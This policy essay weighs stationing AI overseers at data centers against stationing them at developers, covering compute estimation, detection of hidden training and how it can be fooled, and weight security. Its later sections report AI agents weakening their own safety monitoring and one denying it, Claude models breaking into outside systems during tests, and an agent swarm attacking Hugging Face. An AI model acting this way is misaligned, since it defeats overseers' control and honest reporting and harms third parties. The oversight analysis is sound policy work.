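# Should AI Overseers Be Stationed at Data Centers, at AI Developers, or at Both?

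## Who runs the data centers where frontier AI is trained, and what is resident oversight?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, design and train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These companies are called developers. Their staff work in ordinary offices, where they decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The computing happens in very large data centers, many of which belong to other companies and some of which are in other countries. People who want strict regulation of this work often have in mind officials who are permanently stationed inside the regulated company, like the inspectors at nuclear power plants. Those inspectors have one obvious place to work, but officials overseeing frontier AI could be stationed in at least two places, the data center and the developer's offices.

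### What the machines do

A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. A training run is the long computation that sets these weights. The computers give the model an example, compare its output with a target or score it, adjust the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the output, and repeat this for weeks or months. The result is a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions, and the same chips can usually do both training and inference.

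Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. They measure machine time in chip-hours (one AI chip in use for one hour), which is also how cloud companies bill for it. A rough calculation shows why nobody trains a frontier model in an office basement. Suppose a run needs 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, the chip that serves as the industry's yardstick. The run then takes

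10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

One chip would need almost 8,000 years to complete the training run, while a hundred thousand chips would need about 29 days, provided they work as one machine. Each adjustment of the model's weights uses results from all the chips, so they need extremely fast links to one another. The easiest way to provide those links is to put all the chips on one campus with its own power supply and cooling.

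The largest such campus at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of the rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, puts its power capacity at 1,246 megawatts and its computing power at the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s. The size of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are within about 10 kilometers of each other.

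Training the next flagship model is only part of what these data centers do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and a combined category of research and training. Within that combined category, at least in 2024, most of the computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If those proportions still hold, an inspector who visited one of OpenAI's data centers on a random day would most likely find it running experiments or serving customers.

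### A resident inspector's day

Resident oversight means oversight by officials or appointed auditors who are permanently assigned to work at one company or site. The best-known case is the resident inspector program of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. The program began in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. At the end of 2022, the NRC had about 150 residents, who typically live near the plant. The agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with someone who works there.

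Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a site with one or two reactors gets two residents and a site with three reactors gets three. One of them, or a qualified substitute, should be on site every weekday, and a gap in coverage should not exceed three working days. Since a plant's staff could learn to behave well during office hours, inspectors also put in at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, at times they try to keep unpredictable. No resident may stay at one plant for more than ten years. (The limit used to be seven.)

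Resident inspectors spend most of their time walking through the plant, reading records and talking to staff. *Plant Status* (2026), the NRC's instruction for these regular checks, includes a walk through the control room, where the inspector looks for alarms and for readings that do not fit the state of the reactor, and talks to the operators about them. Several times a week, the inspector reads the operators' logs and compares them with what the control panels showed. Residents sit in on the plant's planning meetings to learn what the staff intend to do, and they tour the equipment on which safety depends, sometimes alongside an operator on rounds. They look for corrosion, fire hazards, exhausted staff and signs of tampering. When one question takes more than about half an hour, the inspector opens a formal inspection. Employees can also bring safety concerns directly to the resident.

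The value of this presence is hard to measure, but the agency's budget choices give a hint. The NRC estimates that its minimum inspection program took about 2,000 hours per site each year until the commissioners voted in March 2026 to shrink it. The NRC (2026) expects the changes to cut those hours by 38 percent, yet it kept at least two residents at every operating plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* attributes some of the reduction to smaller and less frequent visits by regional teams, and to remote inspection where documents and interviews suffice. So when the agency had to cut back, it reduced visits before resident staffing. I would not generalize much from this, because the reactors had decades of good performance behind them and the agency was under a presidential order to streamline.

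A resident overseer's usefulness depends on supervisory powers as well as presence on site. Supervision is regulation in which officials have wide rights to information and discretion over what to examine and require. Bank supervisors, for example, can demand almost any internal document, question staff and sit in on meetings, whether or not they are stationed at the bank. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently in the offices of large banks, while British regulators mostly supervise banks without resident examiners. An official stationed on site with no right to see records learns little beyond what the company chooses to show.

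Stationing overseers at a reactor makes sense because much of what goes wrong there is physical, such as a leaking pipe or scaffolding in front of a pump. It also helps that the reactor, its logs and its operators are all at one site, under one company's license. In frontier AI, the hardware, the logs and the people running the training are usually split between sites or companies.

### Who owns the machines

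Some developers own their data centers. Meta owns and uses the Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, which has the computing power of about 770,000 H100s. Google DeepMind uses computers owned by its parent company, Google. An inspector at Prometheus would deal with one company but in more than one place, since Meta runs its business from California.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from compute providers, the companies that run the computers on which models are trained or used. They rent mainly from hyperscalers, the few very large compute providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A simple example is the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Anthropic is the tenant, meaning a customer with exclusive use of part or all of a data center that someone else runs.

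The site in Abilene, Texas, involves more companies. It is the flagship of Stargate, the $500 billion construction program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to the industry directory Data Center Observer. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built the data center. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe for the 900 megawatts next door. The companies involved differ among Stargate sites. Vantage is building two of the seven US sites and STACK Infrastructure is building a third. SoftBank, not Oracle, will own the hardware at two of the sites.

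Anthropic spreads its work over many suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Besides Amazon's campuses, it uses Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which belong to SpaceX, a competitor in AI. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and can leave on three months' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' report on the two companies' stock-market filings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reported that Anthropic added a six-year, $10 billion contract in August 2026 with Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched, so a regulator's list of compute providers from July would not have included it.

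The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each leading developer used at the end of 2025 with Epoch's 2026 data on who owns the main sites. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 | Who owns the machines | Main sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Oracle, Microsoft; G42 in the United Arab Emirates | Abilene, Texas; Fayetteville, Georgia; Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin; a campus in the United Arab Emirates |
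| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Pryor, Oklahoma; Columbus and New Albany, Ohio; more than a dozen others |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, SpaceX, Fluidstack and others | New Carlisle, Indiana; Madison County and Ridgeland, Mississippi; Memphis, Tennessee |
| Meta | 1.00 million | Meta | New Albany, Ohio; Temple, Texas |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX | Memphis, Tennessee |

These figures are uncertain. The 90 percent range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its machines between its AI lab, its cloud customers and everything else. Satellite images show cooling units and substations but, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, may not make clear who owns or uses the chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map built on Epoch AI's data, labels OpenAI's use of the Georgia and Wisconsin sites "likely"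 and Google DeepMind's use of Pryor "speculative." It lists no owner or user for DayOne Nusajaya, a 473-megawatt site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Public information is often not enough to determine where a given model is trained, which someone must know before posting an inspector there.

### Who holds which keys

At a rented site, the operator controls roughly what is outside the machines, and the tenant controls what runs inside them. The operator's guards decide who enters, its technicians replace failed chips and cables, and its engineers run the power, the cooling and the network that links the halls to each other and to the outside. They also collect telemetry, which is automatic readings from the machines, such as power draw, temperature, chip use and network traffic.

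The tenant's engineers log in from their own offices, load the software and training data, start and stop the jobs, and control the passwords and encryption keys that protect the weights. Most of them never need to visit the data center.

The division of control between tenant and operator depends partly on their contract. A tenant that rents bare machines controls nearly everything that runs on them, including the operating system. A tenant that buys a managed service leaves more to the operator, whose software allocates the chips and starts the jobs. Where several companies share the physical side, as at Abilene, three different companies may control access to the substation, the building and the server racks.

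The data center operator and the developer can therefore each do things that the other cannot. Oracle could end a training run at Abilene by cutting the power, but its technicians would not learn from the racks what the model was for or why OpenAI wanted it. OpenAI's researchers could change the same run from a laptop, but they could not stop someone with a valid badge from removing a drive. When a developer owns its data center, one company has both physical and remote access, but the people who have each kind still tend to be different and to work in different cities.

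### One run, several campuses

The chips don't all have to be in one place, although the calculation above assumed they were. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centers, whereas it had trained earlier models such as PaLM-2 in a single one. Google told the trade publication DCD that it had used multiple sites but would not say how many.

The method depends on dividing the work so that the slow links between sites carry as little data as possible. Google groups its AI chips, called TPUs, into large blocks. The chips in a block split the model among themselves and exchange results constantly. Each block has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different portion of the data. After every step, the blocks combine the adjustments they have computed so that all copies stay identical. A single program can direct the whole run, which is important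 for an overseer because the instructions then come from one place even when the computation happens in several.

Linking data centers does not always work. SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It then rented the site out. Distance still has drawbacks, and a developer with one sufficiently large campus may prefer to keep a run there, but a regulator cannot assume that it will. An inspector at one of several linked campuses would be watching only part of a run and could not tell from the building how large that part was.

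The number of data centers adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI covers 99 large AI data centers worldwide, though not all of them do frontier work, while the table lists only five developers. Two residents at each data center would come to 198 people, more than the NRC's whole resident corps.

An inspector at a nuclear reactor who notices something odd can ask the operator about it. At the Abilene data center, the person who could answer is probably in San Francisco and works for a different company from the one that admitted the inspector. An inspector stationed in San Francisco could question that person but couldn't see the machines, and would need another way to check that the developer's screens show every job the machines are running. A government that wants a permanent on-site inspector therefore has to decide where to station one.

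## What can an overseer learn at a data center?

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so it has to know which machines it has rented out, how hard they are working and which have failed. An official posted there would start with Oracle's records of this. The idea of using such records for oversight goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argued that a compute provider can establish the type of work a customer is doing, chiefly whether it is training or inference, and how much computing it used, without reading any confidential code or data.

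### What the operator has on record

An overseer's most reliable record at a data center is the inventory of chips by model and tenant. Manufacturers publish the top speed of each model, so the inventory gives the maximum rate at which a tenant can compute. It is weaker evidence of what the tenant is doing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues could treat a request for tens of thousands of linked chips as a sign of large-scale training. Now that so much computing goes to inference, a cluster of that size could equally be used to answer customers' questions.

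Billing records add information about time, because they show a customer's chip-hours. Heim and colleagues consider these data very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify, which is plausible because the operator would lose money on a wrong bill. But a tenant that leases a whole campus pays for it whether the chips are busy or idle, so its bill shows the chip-hours available to it rather than the number it used. A developer that owns its data center may not bill itself at all, in which case an overseer would have to rely on the company's internal records of which team had which machines.

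Power draw shows whether the chips are busy, because an idle AI chip uses far less electricity than a working one. On its own, it is a much less reliable measure of how many operations the chips perform, because the energy each operation uses depends on the chip's voltage, where it keeps the data and how many digits the numbers have. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy use on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and calculated how much undeclared work a normal-looking power reading could conceal. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of what the machine could have done in the whole period using the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster format. It fell to 6 percent under the most favorable assumptions, which included an overseer who could re-run the declared work under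 the same conditions.

An overseer can learn more about the type of work from network traffic. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly and in regular patterns, and send little to the outside world. A cluster that serves customers receives questions and sends answers all day. The operator's equipment can count this traffic even when the contents are encrypted. Heavy traffic between two machines is good evidence that they are working on the same job, and heavy traffic to another site suggests that machines there are taking part too.

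An overseer can use a plan of the network to work out how large a single job could be, because two halls without a fast link between them cannot efficiently share a training run of the usual kind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the links between chips as a control. Chips would sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links just large enough to carry text. Such a group could run a model that answers questions but would be of little use in a large training run.

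### How large was the run?

To estimate a customer's total computing, Heim and colleagues multiply the number of chips by their top speed, by the time and by utilization, which is the share of the top speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a tenant has 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100, and runs them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilization. The total is

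100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The operator knows how many chips ran and for how long, but usually has to estimate utilization. If utilization is between 30 and 50 percent, the total is between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That estimate is precise enough to compare with legal thresholds. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The tenant in the example would exceed that figure unless utilization was below 13 percent. The estimate is also about 30 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as still in force. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilization, to reach 10²⁶. By the formula, about 38,000 would be enough, so a regulator should not use their figure to decide which customers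 to watch.

A bigger uncertainty is what the tenant did with the computing. The formula gives only the total, which could have gone to one big run or to a mixture of experiments, smaller runs and customers' requests. If the largest run took a quarter of the total in the example, it used 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stayed below the US threshold. The total also depends on the number format, because the A100's top speed doubles when it works with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, and a bill does not show which the tenant used.

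The estimate is therefore better at ruling things out. An overseer can be confident that a tenant with a small budget did not complete a huge run at that site. A tenant with a large budget may or may not have done so. (For a run spread over several sites, somebody would have to add up the totals.)

### Telling training from inference

To find out how a tenant divided its budget, an overseer has to recognize training while it happens. Heim and colleagues cited earlier work in which a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, distinguished ten kinds of AI jobs with 95 percent accuracy. They cautioned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

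A larger test followed in June 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings a second from the chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The 1,404 runs covered nine kinds of Nvidia chip and jobs ranging from training and inference to video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. On runs excluded from its training data, their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at detecting whether a chip was training a model.

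About 3 percent of the 30-second periods without training set off a false alarm, so a chip that served customers all day would cause almost 90 of them. An overseer would have to wait for a pattern over several hours or many chips before asking questions. Accuracy was also considerably lower for some runs that the researchers had disguised in ways new to the classifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, adds that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers.

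The method also depends on who controls the readings, which come from the chip itself through software on the machine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has tampered with them. That is reasonable if the operator, rather than the tenant, runs the basic software, but not if the tenant rents a bare machine or the developer owns the data center. In those cases the method needs tamper-proof hardware and monitoring software that, according to Kimpson and colleagues, do not yet exist. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for substitutes, such as timing how long a chip takes over set tasks, but these give only statistical hints about how heavily someone is using the chip.

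An overseer can avoid the problem by bringing a sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip ran 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier used the recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip adjusts the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a regulator would need physical access to install such a probe, and would probably have to monitor it continuously on site. If the operator instead sends readings over a network, the overseer does not need staff at the data center to collect them.

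*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe, but its program learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods of training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it found all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, tiny by current standards.

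The weak point of this method is the first recording, from which the program learns what is normal. If the operator was secretly training a model during that recording, the program may later classify training as normal and not flag it. Someone the regulator trusts would have to be present for the recording to check what the machine was running.

Attaching probes to 100,000 chips would be a big job, but one meter on the building's power supply might be enough to detect the usual kind of training. In this kind of training, all the chips compute for a moment and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a site and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.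 They had no measurements from a real data center to test the method on, and it does not cover training in which the chips are not synchronized. Batteries, which some sites may install to protect the electricity grid, can smooth the rhythm away. Some inference has a similar rhythm, for example when a developer runs a large batch of test questions.

### When training consists mostly of inference

The distinction between training and inference was clearer in 2024 than it is now, because developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts, called rollouts, is inference, and it takes up most of the running time, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical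 lessons from this kind of training.

Training and serving customers also use some of the same software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one program generates the rollouts and a separate one computes the changes to the weights. The first is often a program that companies also use to serve customers, such as vLLM or SGLang. For much of a training run, then, the chips do almost the same thing as they would for paying users.

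Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, list some differences between serving users and training that an overseer could look for. Users send requests at any time, while a training program has a batch of tasks ready at the start of each round. Finishing the batch quickly matters more than the delay for any one task. Many of the tasks also recur in later rounds. Outgoing traffic may be a simpler clue. A hall that generates text around the clock and sends almost none of it out is probably not serving the public. It could be producing rollouts, but it could also be testing a finished model or running the developer's own AI agents.

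Nobody seems to have measured how well the detectors work in this case. The three experiments on real chips used other kinds of training, mainly adjusting a model directly to fit example data, so their accuracy figures may not apply to reinforcement learning.

The total amount of computing has become harder to interpret too. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a single FLOP figure for reinforcement learning doesn't show how much went into generating rollouts, scoring them and updating the weights. Ansari argues that developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which none of the training thresholds counts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that compensates with more computing during inference. An overseer at the data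 center can still measure inference, because it uses chip-hours like any other job, but two tenants with the same total may have models of very different strength.

### What stays hidden

Even a perfect reading of type and size would leave out most of what determines whether a model is dangerous. An operator cannot tell from its telemetry what data a model was trained on, what the model can do, how it scored on safety tests or what the developer wants it for. The US executive order, for instance, had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But a run on DNA sequences can use the same chips for the same number of hours as a run on web pages, so the operator could not have known which rule applied. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot check such details without seeing the customer's code or data, which the provider's terms of service normally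 forbid.

Some operators could not look at a customer's data even if they were willing to break their contracts. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to compute, and whoever controls the machine can then copy them. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The processor keeps the job in a sealed-off area, holds the keys itself and encrypts whatever leaves that area, so an Oracle technician with full access to the rack should get only scrambled data. The H100 has this feature, and cloud companies increasingly offer it.

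Confidential computing helps protect the weights from the operator's own staff, but it also prevents the operator from inspecting a tenant's code. The inventory, bills, power draw and traffic volume remain available, since none of them depends on access to the job, but the operator may lose readings that its own software used to take inside the machine.

The same feature also lets the processor issue a signed statement about which program it ran. A developer could use this to prove to a regulator that it had run a certain safety test on a certain model, without handing over the test or the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated this method in commercial use, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. If the method matures, it will favor remote oversight, because a regulator can check a signature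 from anywhere.

### What a person in the building adds

All of these estimates start from a list of chips, which somebody has to check against the racks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how inspectors can do this for export controls. The company sends its inventory and a plan of the racks in advance, and the inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample. If 1 percent of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 at random will find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to pick machines in the hall and look them up in the inventory. The same skills would be useful under an international agreement.

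An overseer needs to check more than serial numbers. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for signs of tampering on the labels and check the identity of everyone who shows them around. They rate video inspections as less effective than visits because a company can stage them or generate the footage with AI.

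Occasional visits may be enough for counting chips. A resident overseer is more useful for checking things that can change between visits. For example, technicians can lay a new cable between two halls, move a probe or open the seal on a meter. A resident who walks the halls every week could notice these changes, and could also compare records with what they see, as nuclear inspectors do with operators' logs. If the operator's system lists a hall as idle but the hall is hot and loud, the record is wrong.

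How much this adds depends on who owns the site. At a rented site, the operator's records are a partly independent check on the developer, although an operator may be reluctant to cause trouble for a tenant that pays it billions of dollars a year. At a data center that Google or Meta owns, the company being supervised supplies all the records, so the inspector's own counts and sensors may be the only independent evidence.

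### How well does the site protect the weights?

A site inspector is probably best placed to judge how well the weights are protected against theft, because much of that protection consists of locks, guards, cables and rules about who may enter. The weights are in the building, both in the chips' memory and in checkpoints, copies that the training software saves regularly so that a run can resume after a failure. An inspector can watch whether guards check badges, whether visitors have an escort and what happens to a failed drive.

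The size of the weights helps the defenders. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report based on input from 21 experts, notes that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which nobody can memorize and are hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Sending one terabyte takes a little over two hours on a gigabit-per-second line and about three months on a megabit-per-second line. An inspector who knows the capacity of every line out of the building can work out how quickly a thief could send a model out. But a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, so searches at the exit matter as much as the network.

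The inspector lacks a suitable standard to inspect against. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. Much of their content still applies, but they were written for other kinds of data center. The standards concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves the building, where security software can inspect it. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data also flow between the chips, and the usual software may not be able to inspect it fast enough.

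The study found other gaps that an inspector would need to know about. Servers contain a small second computer that technicians use to restart or repair them remotely, and an intruder who gained control of this management system could spread through the whole cluster. The standards do not adequately cover who may read or alter checkpoints, even though each one is a portable copy of the model. They also give little guidance on whether to interrupt a run after a suspected break-in, when every lost hour of computing is expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the strictest general controls of the US standards agency NIST and adapting them to AI clusters.

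Outside classified facilities, the standards also rarely call for adequate protection against leaks of electrical and radio signals from hardware. IAPS warns that attackers could use these signals to work out encryption keys. An inspector's probe uses the same kind of signals to recognize training, so a regulator that installed probes would have to guard the recordings carefully, and the companies could legitimately ask how it would do so.

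Heim and colleagues judged that the normal precautions of a careful provider and customer would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state hackers. A resident inspector could press the operator to strengthen the site's defenses against such hackers. But the developer's engineers log in remotely, and a theft through one of their accounts could look like ordinary work to an inspector at the data center.

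## What can an overseer learn only at the developer?

Suppose someone copies a model's weights from Abilene through an OpenAI engineer's account. OpenAI's access records would show whose account it was, what else the user opened that night and whether anyone had approved the copy. Much of the evidence about a frontier model consists of code, messages, logs and what the staff remember, and the developer controls nearly all of it. This evidence is also in fewer places than the machines are. Anthropic rents machines from half a dozen owners, but its own staff direct the work on every campus, so one team with access to Anthropic's systems could follow a project from Amazon's machines to SpaceX's.

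### What an overseer would ask for

A developer shapes a model largely by choosing what it learns from. In reinforcement learning, that includes the reward, which is the score for each attempt. A coding model that earns points whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. Changing a few lines of the scoring code can determine which it learns, without changing how much power the chips draw. An overseer would ask for a list of data sources and of what the developer filtered out, the scoring code with its history of changes, and a sample of the highest-scoring attempts. The sample is probably the most useful, because a person reading it may notice cheating that the scoring code rewarded.

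Outsiders also see only a selection of a developer's safety tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. An overseer would therefore want a record of every safety test the developer started, including abandoned ones, with the model version, pass mark and full transcripts for each. Transcripts can also show whether the model recognized that it was being tested, in which case good behavior proves less. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

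Developers also use their best models before anyone else can. On July 15, 2026, the date Anthropic's assessment covers, only the company's own staff could use its most capable model. Such a model may write code for its successor or run experiments, with access to systems that no customer can reach. At the data center, this work looks like any other inference. The overseer would need a list of all models in use, released or not, and of what each may do without a person's approval. Some of the supporting records already exist. Anthropic's assessment describes a review before staff may use a new model, automated checks of what models have done, reviews of code changes, and filters that block certain actions.

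Incident logs are the largest body of evidence, and a case at Anthropic shows how hard they are to search. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The company found no further cases of similar severity.

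A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at one minute each. An overseer therefore has to rely on automated searches, and in this case a Claude model was looking for misconduct by other Claude models. Random sampling works well for finding missing chips but is little help with rare incidents. An overseer who read 3,000 random transcripts and found nothing could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than one transcript in a thousand contained an incident, which would still allow for as many as 481,000. A better check would be to plant transcripts of known violations among the real ones and count how many the search finds.

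Finally, an overseer at the developer can examine how the company decided to continue a training run, let staff use a model or release it. The evidence is in the minutes, the risk assessment given to the executives, any objections from staff and the company's safety thresholds at the time. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's assessment and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An overseer with the minutes could find out whether Anthropic's executives had discussed that possibility and why they rejected it.

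### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two recent incidents at OpenAI would have looked very different to an overseer at a data center than to one at the company. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI said that in both, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it, according to an ABC News report, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

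A developer's logs of such a case could contain the instruction, the agent's later actions, any reasoning it wrote down, and its denial. An overseer could compare these with the record of changes to the monitoring system to establish how long the monitoring was weaker and what the agent did in that time. The overseer could also look for other agents that received similar instructions and ask the engineers how they found the problem.

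The data center operator would see almost none of this. Its equipment would register busy chips, normal power draw and encrypted traffic. Even if the weakened monitoring sent less data over the network, the drop would probably be too small to notice, and an operator that noticed it would not know what it meant.

The incident also shows that relying on the developer's logs is risky, because an agent that can weaken monitoring may leave gaps in them. An overseer should therefore ask where the developer keeps its logs and which agents and employees can alter them. A copy sent directly to a system no agent can change is better evidence than a more detailed log that an agent can edit. An agent is less likely to be able to change the operator's records of chip-hours, but those records show only that a machine was available or working.

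### Supervision, continuous attention and the company as a whole

Wills makes the legal argument for overseeing developers in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organization GovAI. Wills argues that supervision suits frontier AI because officials do not yet know which detailed rules to write. With rights like those of bank supervisors, they could learn about models that a developer has not made public. At first they might only pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

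California's experience supports Wills's point about detailed rules. SB 53, a state law enacted in 2025, requires developers to notify the government of critical safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, notes that it is unclear whether even this attack met the law's threshold for a report. Bauer-Kahan is promoting a stricter bill, so she has a reason to stress the gap. But a supervisor with access to OpenAI's logs could have asked about the attack whether or not the law required a report.

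*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full article behind Wills's essay, recommends supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim and the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. A deadline for incident reports, for instance, can be an ordinary rule. Wills's scheme depends on the data center in one respect. The law would forbid companies to train a model above a certain amount of computing unless they submit to supervision. A developer could understate its computing to avoid supervision, and the compute provider has the most independent records for checking the developer's figures.

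Officials with rights to a developer's information have two reasons to use them continuously, through a team that deals only with that developer. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but a model may help to build its successor months before being released. A company can also prepare for an examination if it knows the date and contents. The team would receive data automatically from the company's monitoring, read regular reports, ask unscheduled questions and meet people from the board down to the engineers. Over time it would learn what is normal there, and might notice that a familiar test was missing from a report. Brundage and colleagues also want continuous monitoring, arguing that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks of an audit.

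Overseers may not need to be on site for any of this, since an official can read a developer's logs over a secure connection. Examining the inside of a model is probably an exception, because it is safer for the overseer to visit the developer than for the developer to send out another copy of the weights that someone could steal. Anthropic's fourth incident came to light because the company was about to share transcripts with METR, which is a small piece of evidence that access can be useful without being on site.

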